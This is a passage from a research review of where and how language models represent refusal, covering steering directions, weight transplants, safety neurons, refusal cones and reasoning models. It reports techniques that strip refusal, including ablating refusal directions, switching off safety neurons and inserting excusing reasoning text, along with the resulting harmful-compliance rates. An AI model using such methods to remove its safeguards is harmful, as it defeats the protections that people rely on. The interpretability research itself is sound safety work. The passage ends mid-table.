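The early-layer result is less consistent than this range suggests. Doubling the component increased refusals, but multiplying it by 5 nearly eliminated them. Reversing it did almost nothing, while reversing and tripling it made the model refuse most safe images too. If these changes had adjusted the model's assessment of safety, refusals should have changed more steadily and more selectively. Some of the effect may come from distorting the image representation, and the experiment didn't include a random direction for comparison.

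The later layers also affected refusal. Refusals of safe images there ranged from 20% to 66%. In another test, scaling up all activations at layers 18 to 22 by 15% raised refusals of unsafe images from 72% to 96% and of safe ones from 26% to 91%. So the experiment shows that a direction can separate images well without giving much control over refusals of unsafe ones, even at layers that influence refusal.

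*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the first three layers of the text model Llama-3.2 1B separated harmful from harmless prompts with 65% to 88% accuracy, but steering at those layers did not reduce refusal. In the second half of the model, both separation and steering worked well.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* restored refusals in a multilingual model by adding a harm direction at early and middle layers. A second direction, nearer the output and computed from the difference between refused and answered requests, separated the two groups cleanly, but adding it restored refusal in at most one of five cases. This second direction was also almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, so it may mostly record a refusal that other parts of the model have already produced.

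Harmful and harmless prompts can be easy to separate even in a model that hardly ever refuses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tested Codestral-Mamba 7B, a code-writing model with little safety training. At the best layer, a probe separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, but the model rarely refused either kind. Amplifying the supposed refusal direction never produced a refusal. It left the output unchanged at low strengths and turned it to nonsense at higher ones.

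## Which weights produce refusal?

A model's weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. The model uses them to compute activations, which are numbers that depend on the prompt. If researchers find a refusal signal in the activations at layer 12, weights in many earlier layers may have produced it. Editing only layer 12's weights would leave those earlier contributions in place.

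A weight can matter to refusal in three ways. The model may need it in order to refuse, safety training may have changed it, or editing it may be a good way to change how often the model refuses. A weight can matter in one of these ways without mattering in the others. For example, weights that help a model understand a request may be essential for refusing it, even if safety training never changed them. Researchers have looked for weights that matter in each of these ways, and their answers differ.

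### Copying weights into a matched model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested which weights transfer refusal from one model to another. They used a safety-trained model and a matched model without that training. The two models share an architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The researchers copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

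The main pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, and RealSafe-R1-7B, its counterpart with safety training on about 15,000 examples. For their larger test, the researchers kept 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Copying none of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model should therefore give about 0 refusals, and copying all of them about 100. They filtered 100 harmless prompts in the same way, so the safety-trained model wrongly refuses all of them.

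| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All weights in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| All weights in the second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| All weights in the first, middle or last five layers | 8 in each case | 0 in each case |

The MLP weights clearly account for more of the difference between the two models, but there are also many more of them. Going by this architecture's published dimensions, the MLP blocks hold about seven times as many weights as the attention blocks, close to the ratio of 61 to 8. So the result doesn't show that a typical MLP weight contributes more to refusal than a typical attention weight.

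The second pair is better evidence for that. It is built on Llama-3.1 8B, whose MLP blocks hold about four times as many weights as its attention blocks. Across three sets of 30 harmful prompts, copying the MLP weights restored refusal on 42 of the 90, while copying the attention weights restored it on 5.

In the main pair, the refusal counts from copying the MLP weights alone and the attention weights alone add up to 69. Copying both would reproduce the safety-trained model, which refused all 100 prompts when the researchers selected them, so about 30 of the refusals seem to need both kinds of weight.

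### Is refusal concentrated in the middle layers?

Zong and colleagues then copied MLP weights four layers at a time. Layers 8–11, counting from zero, restored the most refusals, 13 out of 100. Layers 20–23 restored 11, layers 4–7 restored 8, and the other four blocks restored between 4 and 7 each. The researchers conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network, noting that layers 8–11 also came first in all six of their smaller searches, which covered both model pairs and three prompt sets.

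These numbers support a much weaker claim. If the seven blocks shared the 61 refusals equally, each would supply about 9. The best block supplied roughly one and a half times that and led the next best by two prompts. Layers 8–11 are in the first half of the model, yet copying the second half restored nearly twice as many refusals as copying the first.

The six smaller searches look less impressive given the margins. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 after copying a single block.

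| Model pair | Prompt set | Layers 8–11 | Best other block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and RealSafe | TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek and RealSafe | SGXSTest | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek and RealSafe | AdvBench | 10 | 9 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 1 | 0 |

Whenever one block of layers led the others, it led by a single prompt. The researchers broke ties by counting replies that were safe without being explicit refusals, and layers 8–11 won both ties. A block that repeatedly wins by so little may be slightly better than the others, but that is very different from holding most of the refusal behavior.

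Chance may also account for some of the counts. The models generated text with some randomness, so the unmodified model might have refused a few of the selected prompts on a second run. Zong and colleagues don't report such a run. On the 100 prompts, four different transplants (the attention weights and the three groups of five layers) each produced exactly 8 refusals, and some of those could have occurred without any transplant.

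### Weights that work together

In the Llama pair, copying a single block restored almost no refusals. Of 24 tests (eight blocks on three prompt sets), 21 restored none, and the best restored 2 out of 30. Copying all the MLP weights restored more, with 21, 4 and 17 refusals on the three sets.

One possible explanation is that refusal needs several blocks in sequence. For example, the weights in one block might write a harm signal that the weights in a later block turn into a refusal. Copying only the earlier block would then add a signal that no later layer uses, and copying only the later block would add weights that have no signal to act on. Each block would score zero when copied alone, even though refusal depends on both.

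The choice of recipient might matter too. The safety-trained Llama model was fine-tuned from the instruct version of Llama-3.1 8B, according to the paper, but the recipient is called only "Llama-3.1 8B", which could mean the pretrained model. If so, the copied weights had to supply some ordinary chat behavior as well as refusal, which would make copying a single block even less likely to work.

The main pair also shows signs of cooperation. Zong and colleagues started with the best block and kept adding whichever remaining block raised refusals most.

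| MLP layers added | Refusals out of 100 | Change | Refusals when copied alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 13 | – | 13 |
| 16–19 | 29 | +16 | 4 to 7 |
| 20–23 | 42 | +13 | 11 |
| 24–27 | 52 | +10 | 4 to 7 |
| 4–7 | 54 | +2 | 8 |
| 12–15 | 64 | +10 | 4 to 7 |
| 0–3 | 61 | −3 | 4 to 7 |

Layers 16–19 restored at most 7 refusals alone but added 16 when layers 8–11 were already in place. Layers 12–15 added 10 refusals once layers 4–7 were in place. This is odder because the search always takes the largest gain available, so layers 12–15 could have added no more than 2 one step earlier. Either layers 4–7 and 12–15 work together, or the counts vary by several prompts from run to run.

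The fall from 64 to 61 at the end is too small to mean much, but some of the falls on the 30-prompt sets were larger. In the main pair, adding layers 0–3 last cut refusals on TwinPrompt from 24 to 19. In the Llama pair, adding layers 20–23 cut refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4 but raised them on TwinPrompt from 12 to 21. Five of the six searches included at least one fall, and different blocks caused them. So a block's effect seems to depend on the prompts and on which other blocks are present, and its score alone is a poor measure of its importance.

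Copying weights from a safety-trained model into one without safety training shows which weights are enough to produce refusal. To learn which weights the safety-trained model needs in order to refuse, researchers would have to copy weights the other way, which Zong and colleagues didn't do.

### Safety layers

In two papers from ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, researchers looked for the weights that a safety-trained model relies on. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a few consecutive layers near the middle are crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. Its researchers then froze these layers, leaving their weights unchanged while fine-tuning the rest of the model on new data. Fine-tuning often weakens refusal, but they report that freezing the safety layers preserved much of it without hurting performance on the new task.

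The researchers located the layers in two steps. First, they compared the model's activations for pairs of questions at each layer. In the early layers, the activations for a harmless and a harmful question are as similar as those for two harmless questions. In the middle layers, a gap opens between the two kinds of pairs, and it later levels off. The layers where the gap widens give a rough location. The researchers then found the exact boundaries by multiplying all the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counting how many of 731 harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refused. They extended the range one layer at a time and looked for the point where the effect on refusals peaked.

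Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated both steps in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* The gap opened at about the same depth with all ten sets of harmful questions, but the boundaries did not replicate. Without the original scoring code, they used GPT-4 to judge refusals, and they could not reproduce the published refusal counts for Llama 2. With other sets of alarming-sounding questions, refusals peaked when the upper boundary was at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 in Llama 2, and at layer 13, 16 or 28 in Llama 3, depending on the set. Some curves had several peaks, which is hard to reconcile with a single contiguous band of layers.

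The measurement of activations replicates, but the step that changes weights does not. The measurement shows where harmful and harmless prompts become easier to separate, which is good evidence about the layer where the signal appears but weak evidence about which weights produce it.

### Safety neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, worked at a much finer scale. (They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.) They define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, in either an attention or an MLP block. To measure how important a neuron is for a prompt x, they set its weights to zero and record how far the layer's output h moves:

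importance = ‖ h(x, neuron removed) − h(x) ‖

A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold on every harmful prompt in a set. These neurons made up less than 1% of the parameters in each of three chat models. The researchers switched off these neurons, about 0.5% of all neurons, and used keyword matching to measure how often the models answered harmful requests.

| Model | Unmodified | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
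|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4% | 6% | 87% |
| Llama-3 8B | 19% | 22% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 39% | 87% |

Keyword matching can misclassify nonsense as compliance, but the models still worked. Their average scores on knowledge and mathematics tests fell by only 1 to 3 points.

Zhao and colleagues place the safety mechanism in "the first several layers". When they switched off safety neurons from the first layer onward, refusal had almost completely broken down after 10 layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, and after 16 in Llama 3. When they started from the last layer and worked backward, refusal held until nearly all the safety neurons were off. In Llama 2, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention blocks.

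### Why the methods disagree

The disagreement over depth is smaller than it sounds. All three of these models have 32 layers, so the first 10 to 16 make up about a third to a half of the model and could easily include part of a middle band. Layers 8–11 in the transplant experiments also come before the halfway point.

The two methods would still tend to favor different depths. A gap between harmful and harmless activations has to build up before it is visible, so measuring the gap will point to later layers than the ones that started it. Switching off neurons tends to favor early layers, because every later layer works from their output and damage there can disrupt computations throughout the model.

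The neuron method also scores each neuron by how much it changes a layer's output on harmful prompts, not by how much it changes refusal. It doesn't compare harmful prompts with harmless ones at this stage, so it can select neurons that help process any request. The selected neurons can't all be essential to general processing, or the capability scores would have collapsed, but some probably contribute to both refusal and general processing.

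The disagreement over attention and MLP weights probably has a different cause. Copying weights between matched models can reveal only what safety training changed. Suppose an attention block brings the dangerous part of a request to the template tokens, and its weights are identical in both models. Zhao and colleagues would count that block because switching it off would stop refusal, but Zong and colleagues would miss it because copying identical weights changes nothing. This explanation fits the earlier results on activations. Siu and colleagues found the largest contributions to the refusal direction in attention blocks, while Weng and colleagues found that post-training mainly increased the push toward refusal from MLP blocks.

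The same reasoning could reconcile two findings about language. Zhao and colleagues looked for safety neurons separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that any two languages typically shared less than 30% of them. But Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction from one language worked in nearly all the others. Since many parts of a model can contribute to one signal, different weights may process the request in each language and still produce a signal along the same direction.

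### Do other prompts lead to the same weights?

If safety neurons are a fixed part of the model, different harmful prompts should reveal the same ones. Li and colleagues ran the neuron search with ten prompt sets in each of four models and measured the overlap:

overlap = (neurons found with all ten sets) / (neurons found with at least one set)

The overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. When the researchers removed neurons important for ordinary harmless instructions, the overlap among the rest fell to between 0.14 and 0.19. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region.

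Overlap across ten sets is a strict measure, though. Suppose each set identifies 100 neurons, of which 80 are common to all ten sets and 20 appear in no other set. The overlap is 80 / (80 + 200), or 0.29, even though any two sets share 80% of their neurons. By that standard, an overlap of 0.48 to 0.62 indicates a large common core. The drop after filtering is more damaging, because it means the neurons in the common core were especially likely to be also used for ordinary requests.

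The choice of prompts also mattered. In Llama-3 8B, nine of the ten prompt sets came from the same source. Adding one of these last reduced the filtered overlap by only 3%, while adding the set from a different source last reduced it by 24%. A region that seems stable across several similar prompt sets can still change when a new kind of prompt is added.

Evidence from freezing is mixed too. Li and colleagues note that in both ICLR papers, freezing the identified weights helped preserve refusal during fine-tuning. But Wei and colleagues (2024), who had identified individual weights, found that freezing them did not stop fine-tuning attacks. Freezing a weight fixes its value, but fine-tuning can still change its effect by altering the signal it receives from earlier layers or the way later layers respond to it. So the frozen weights may have produced refusal in the original model even if freezing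 them doesn't preserve it.

### Removing one attention head

If a single attention head were responsible for refusal, removing it should make the model comply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports an experiment that removed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B (12 in each of 28 layers), one at a time. The refusal rate never dropped. The removals did change the model's next-token scores, so they were having an effect.

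So no single head is indispensable in this small model, at least for the tested prompts. Heads may still be important, because the remaining ones could supply enough of the signal when one is removed, as with single layers and blocks.

The result may not hold for other models. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed one safety-related head and the rate of harmful replies rose 16-fold. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a 16-fold rise from a low starting rate, such as from 1% to 16%, can still leave most harmful requests refused.

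### The best place to edit may not be the place of storage

Researchers who study factual knowledge in language models met a similar problem earlier. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps in choosing which weights to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, had learned.

The researchers located each fact with Causal Tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model becomes less likely to give the correct answer. The method then restores the normal activations at a few layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Layers that recover more of this probability when restored appear to carry more of the fact. Separately, the researchers edited the weights of one MLP layer at a time to make the model give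 a false answer, and scored how well each edit worked.

Edits did not work better at layers with larger tracing effects, though they should if the best place to edit is where the fact is stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

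Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance in those scores probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves tracing little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. So the lack of a useful relationship isn't only a result of edits succeeding at almost every layer.

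Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so, so an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added. They conclude that tracing shows where a model's activations carry a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights will alter what the model says.

The same distinction applies to refusal, although Hase and colleagues studied only facts. The transplants by Zong and colleagues show where new weights can install refusal in a model that lacks it. That makes them closer to edits, though Zong and colleagues say they show where safety information is stored. The same issue arises with Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which trained only the safety neurons in the pretrained Llama-2 7B. The average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 99% to 5%, which shows those neurons are a good place to add refusal. It would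 be evidence that refusal normally resides there only if training the same number of other neurons worked much less well.

A later paper, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), found that location can matter after all, depending on how researchers find it and what they want from the edit. Edits guided by methods that judge a component only by its effect on the output often did no better than updating the whole model, which confirmed the doubts about those methods. The researchers then looked for the MLP layers that retrieve a fact about a subject before later components turn it into an answer. For facts about athletes, for example, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the athlete's sport rose quickly.

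In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to these lookup layers held up better than edits made by output-based methods. The old answer was less likely to return when the researchers asked a multiple-choice question instead of the original one. It was also harder to bring back when they retrained each model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. The output-based methods had concentrated their changes on the components that extract the answer, which left more of the underlying knowledge in place.

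Refusal might work the same way. Editing the late MLP blocks that make refusal words more likely could change the refusal rate on familiar prompts, but editing the weights that link recognizing harm to refusing might be more likely to still work when someone rephrases the request. To test this, researchers could edit each group of weights by a similar amount, then compare refusals on new wording and after further training.

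## Is there one refusal direction or several?

A layer sweep usually tests one direction per layer. If refusal uses several directions at a layer, removing one may leave enough others for the model to keep refusing, and the layer will look unimportant in the sweep.

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation extends at least 2.5 units along either of two perpendicular directions. Two harmful prompts have activations (8, 2) and (2, 8), and harmless prompts average (0, 0). The difference in means is (5, 5), which points halfway between the two directions. Removing this difference-in-means direction from the harmful activations leaves (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Each still extends 3 units along one of the original directions, so the model refuses both prompts. Removing both original directions would leave (0, 0).

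### Searching by optimization

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by starting from a random vector and adjusting it step by step toward three goals. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it should make the model answer harmful ones and leave replies to harmless prompts unchanged. The 2024 selection procedure uses much the same tests, but it can only choose among differences in mean activations.

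In seven models, ablating the optimized direction produced about as much harmful compliance as ablating the difference in means from the same layer, with scores differing by at most 2.3 points. The optimized direction also reduced TruthfulQA performance by 40% less on average. So the difference in means isn't the only effective direction at its layer, and it isn't the one with the fewest side effects. The optimized directions weren't found fully independently, though, because the researchers used replies from models steered with the difference in means as training targets.

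In Qwen2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token gave a difference-in-means direction that passed the standard tests. Wollschläger and colleagues say optimization allows a freer choice of layer, so some of the rejected layers may contain a usable direction that averaging misses. But they trained their directions at the layer the standard search had chosen, so their main comparison doesn't show how well directions from other layers would work.

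### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. Picture two arrows on a sheet of paper that start at the same point, one pointing up and the other pointing right. The cone contains both arrows and every direction between them:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or more

Here b₁ and b₂ are the two arrows that form the edges of the cone. The amounts cannot be negative, because adding the reverse of a refusal direction would make refusal less likely. With three perpendicular arrows, the cone looks like the corner of a room.

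The researchers wanted a cone in which every direction controls refusal, so they optimized its edges together with random directions between them. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But when they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest ones suppressed refusal much less well as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

A single refusal signal could produce a cone, so finding a cone doesn't prove that a model has several. Suppose refusal depends only on how far an activation extends along a direction w, and researchers test another direction whose cosine similarity with w is c. Adding the test direction has c times the effect of adding w, and ablating it removes only a fraction c² of the signal. If w runs through the middle of a cone with n perpendicular edges, c is 1/√n for each edge.

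| Dimensions of the cone | Effect of adding an edge, compared with adding w | Share of the signal that ablating an edge removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 45% | 20% |

Removing half of the signal might be enough to stop a refusal, so ablating any one direction in a two-dimensional cone could work. In larger cones, directions near the edges should stop suppressing refusal when ablated before they stop inducing it when added. Wollschläger and colleagues found this pattern in the Qwen2.5 models, where adding most directions in high-dimensional cones still induced refusal, even though ablating many of them no longer suppressed it. The number of dimensions in a cone is therefore not the number of separate mechanisms.

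Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the directions have different effects. For each harmful prompt, they sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one. With few samples, this worked better than ablating one direction and sampling the same number of replies. Different directions therefore seem to work on different prompts, although the advantage disappeared with more samples.

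### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but it can change that component in later layers. Suppose an activation extends 4 units along v and 1 unit along a perpendicular direction r, and a later layer adds half a unit along r for every unit along v. The component along r normally rises to 3, but if researchers ablate v first, it stays at 1.

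Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each of the two in turn. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions v and r meet it if ablating v leaves the activations' cosine similarity with r unchanged at every layer, and ablating r does the same for v:

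cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v)

No real pair of directions will match exactly, so the researchers trained new directions to keep the changes small over the first 90% of the layers. They found several directions per model that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. These directions suppressed refusal better than random vectors did, though the later ones were weaker.

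In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these independent directions together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such gain, as we would expect if they were near-copies of one signal. This is the paper's best evidence for more than one mechanism. But it took four independent directions to outperform a single difference-in-means direction, so that direction already captures most of what they control.

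### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions with missing information or requests to transcribe audio they can't hear. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance. Some involve harmful content, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others involve incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treat the model as a person. One covers over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

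In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for hate speech and crime have a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests are almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Most pairs fall in between. Directions computed from separate samples of one category have similarities of about 0.96 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

Yet adding these different directions has much the same effect. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse more than 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts. That is weak evidence of similarity, because a strong enough push along many directions might do the same. Results at intermediate strengths are more informative:

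| Category that supplied the direction | Relative strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 98% | 65% |
| Help with crimes | 1 | 98% | 66% |
| Treating the model as a person | 2 | 100% | 66% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2 | 98% | 71% |

Some directions need twice the strength, but they reach nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. There are exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left refusal rates close to their original 50% even at the strength where the other ten directions produced refusals almost every time.

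The directions differ more in the reasons the model gives for refusing. With the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests cited its own limitations, while 88% cited safety or ethics with the crime direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar split. Adding either a direction from refusals over missing knowledge or one from safety refusals generally raises the refusal rate, but in a matched example, each direction pushed the model toward the kind of reason given in the refusals it came from.

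### How many directions can act as one control

Directions can differ and still share a component. Suppose each category's direction has a component of 0.7 along a shared refusal signal, and the rest is specific to the category and perpendicular to everything else. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is typical of the measured values. Adding 10 units of any of them moves an activation 7 units along the shared signal. If that signal determines whether the model refuses, all eleven directions have the same effect on whether it refuses, though the category-specific parts can change the wording.

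A direction with less of the shared signal can have the same effect if researchers add more of it. Ablation has no strength to adjust, so it reveals differences that addition hides. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction and tested the models on harmful or otherwise unsuitable prompts, from all eleven categories, that the models had previously refused. The table shows how many of these prompts the models stopped refusing.

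| Model | Directions from one category | Best direction from mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14% | 81% |
| Llama-3 8B | 14% to 39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1% to 74% | 87% |

Mixing categories helps because averaging their directions preserves what they share and partly cancels what is specific to each. In the example above, ablating one category's direction removes 0.7², or 49%, of the shared signal. The average of all eleven has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with that signal, so ablating it removes about 91%. The result in the last column is still a single direction, so a direction taken from one category can fail even where a single direction is enough.

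The mixed results are the best of several attempts, though. When the researchers drew three prompts from each category, five random draws averaged only 35% to 46%. The choice of prompts therefore matters a great deal, and a layer could look unimportant in a sweep because of the prompts used to compute its direction.

Joad and colleagues attribute the shared control to a core of common features. They ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At the three layers they tested in Gemma, any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. But incomplete requests and over-refusal shared 849 at one of these layers, where their directions are almost perpendicular. Comparing lists this long evidently hides large differences in how strongly each feature contributes, so the ablation results are better evidence.

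Switching off features can also partly separate different kinds of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that switching off harmful-content features halfway through Gemma 2 9B had little effect on the model's refusals of questions about its own instructions. In a second test, also small, switching off features tied to those questions cut refusals of them from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%. Many of the lost refusals became deflections, so the model still disclosed little.

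Refusal training may help explain why there is a shared signal. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) argues that repetitive refusal openings push activations for many different harmful requests in the same direction, because training updates have a large common component when every example teaches the model to begin with the same word. Labunets measures the variety of openings as 1 divided by the share of the most common first token, which gives 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 10 if ten first tokens are equally common. In OLMo-2 1B, the changes produced by training on refusal openings only partly matched the directions that represent refusal in the finished model, so other parts of training probably contribute too.

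### Two small models

An informal 2026 forum study suggests that models differ in how consistent the refusal direction is across layers. In Qwen 1.8B, the early layers gave quite different directions, but the direction stayed nearly the same from about layer 14 of 24 onward. Removing the layer 15 direction throughout the model produced a compliance score of about 91%.

In Llama-3.2 1B, only nearby layers gave similar directions, and the similarity faded with distance. The best direction, which gave the 21% compliance mentioned earlier, came from layer 9. Removing directions from four neighboring layers together raised compliance to about 36%. A rerun with 500 prompts gave these results:

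| Directions removed from Llama-3.2 1B | Compliance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| The best one | 25% | 95% |
| The best three | 37% | 94% |
| The best five | 30% | 92% |
| One from each of 15 layers | 33% | 82% |

The experimenter concluded that this model's refusal occupies several dimensions. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit the possibility that the model uses one direction at each layer and that this direction changes from layer to layer. In that case, removing directions from other layers as well would remove some of the signal that layer 9's direction misses.

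Removing each layer's own direction at that layer would help show whether one direction turns from layer to layer or several directions matter at each layer. In the first case, this should prevent many more refusals than removing layer 9's direction everywhere, while in the second, many refusals should remain. The study doesn't report this test. Removing even 15 directions left most refusals in place, so differences in means may be a poor way to find this model's refusal signal.

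### Which version of the claim survives?

The most direct test of how many directions refusal needs is in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* by Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared languages. They added or removed one, two, three or five directions to find when more directions stopped helping. For refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using more than one direction gave no further benefit. Three methods of computing directions produced different directions that worked about equally well.

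One direction was not enough to control refusal in general. When Wang and colleagues also told the models to refuse everything, including a request to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not reliably control the refusals. This may be partly because the models were following an instruction, which could involve different computations from recognizing harm. In Qwen, removing three or more directions also made replies less coherent, so those results are weaker evidence about refusal.

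Their ablation covered the middle third of the layers, and their equations give each layer its own direction. "One direction" here means one per layer, and it could differ between layers. This is a weaker claim than saying that one fixed direction works throughout the model.

Ablating one direction may not remove every refusal, even for harmful requests. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating the difference-in-means direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 65% in Qwen2.5 7B. With the paper's own method, ablating one direction raised it to 77% and ablating five raised it to 96%. Two other methods gained much less from extra directions, reaching 72% and 74% with five. Ablating random directions had no such effect except in the smallest model tested, Qwen3 1.7B.

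Over-refusal may involve more directions than refusal of harmful prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that in the middle layers, activations for over-refused prompts take more dimensions to describe than those for refused harmful prompts. This evidence is only suggestive because it measures how varied the activations are, not how many dimensions affect refusal.

In many chat models, one well-chosen direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests. That direction is not unique, it does not cover every kind of refusal, and in some models researchers have not found one that works well. If a single direction tested at a layer fails to control refusal, researchers should try directions derived from other prompts, and several directions at once, before concluding that the layer has no role in refusal.

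## Do reasoning models and other designs have such a layer?

Most of the evidence so far comes from dense chat models, which use all their weights for every token and start the reply as soon as the prompt ends. The last template token is a natural place to look for a refusal signal in these models because the next token begins the answer. Many newer models work differently. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, mixture-of-experts models use only some of their MLP weights for each token, and looped models run the same layers several times.

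### When the model reasons first

In a reasoning model, hundreds of tokens can separate the end of the prompt from the start of the reply. A refusal signal could form at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning, or at the template tokens that close the reasoning. The written reasoning can also carry the signal forward, because once the model has written that a request breaks its rules, it can recompute a refusal signal from those words at every later token.

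*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested whether a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. Four open reasoning models each wrote five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then five replies from each chain. In all four models, replies from the same chain were much more consistent than replies from different chains, so the prompt alone did not settle the outcome. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, fixing the chain left almost no variation, but this model refused so often that there was little variation to begin with.

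Small differences in how a model's reasoning begins can affect whether it refuses. For one harmful request, the paper made a distilled DeepSeek model start its reasoning with different sentences and ran each version 15 times. The model complied almost every time when it began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might", and refused every time when it began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to".

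The paper uses prompts like this one because their outcomes varied from chain to chain, and most prompts seem less sensitive. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a probe on the activation at the first reasoning token. In four models, including GPT-OSS, the probe predicted whether the final reply would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations rarely changed the outcome. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts.

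These findings are compatible. The probe's input depends only on the prompt and one generated token, so it can't distinguish two chains of thought that share a prompt and first token. The probe shows that the outcome differs predictably between prompts, while the other experiment measured how much the outcome varies for a single prompt. The outcome could be nearly settled before the reasoning starts for most prompts and still open for a minority. Even if a probe can predict the outcome at the end of the prompt, intervening there might not change it.

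Reblitz-Richardson found that inserting reasoning text can overturn GPT-OSS's usual response. The model refused a harmless request in all seven cases tried when the inserted reasoning described the request as harmful. It complied with a harmful request in six of ten cases when the reasoning excused the request, and in five of ten on a repeat. The model did not write this reasoning itself, so the test does not show how often this happens in normal use.

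The signal can also change just before the reply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track refusal through the chain of thought. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, the signal stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped at the last few tokens, in the template region. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. A measurement taken only at the end of the prompt would miss the drop.

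### Steering with and without the reasoning

*Beyond a Single Direction* (May 2026) provides the clearest test of how reasoning interferes with a refusal direction. It used one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. The researchers computed a difference in means at the end of either the prompt or the reasoning, then subtracted a multiple of it at one layer across all token positions. They varied what happened to the chain of thought.

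| Chain of thought | Direction subtracted during the reply | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
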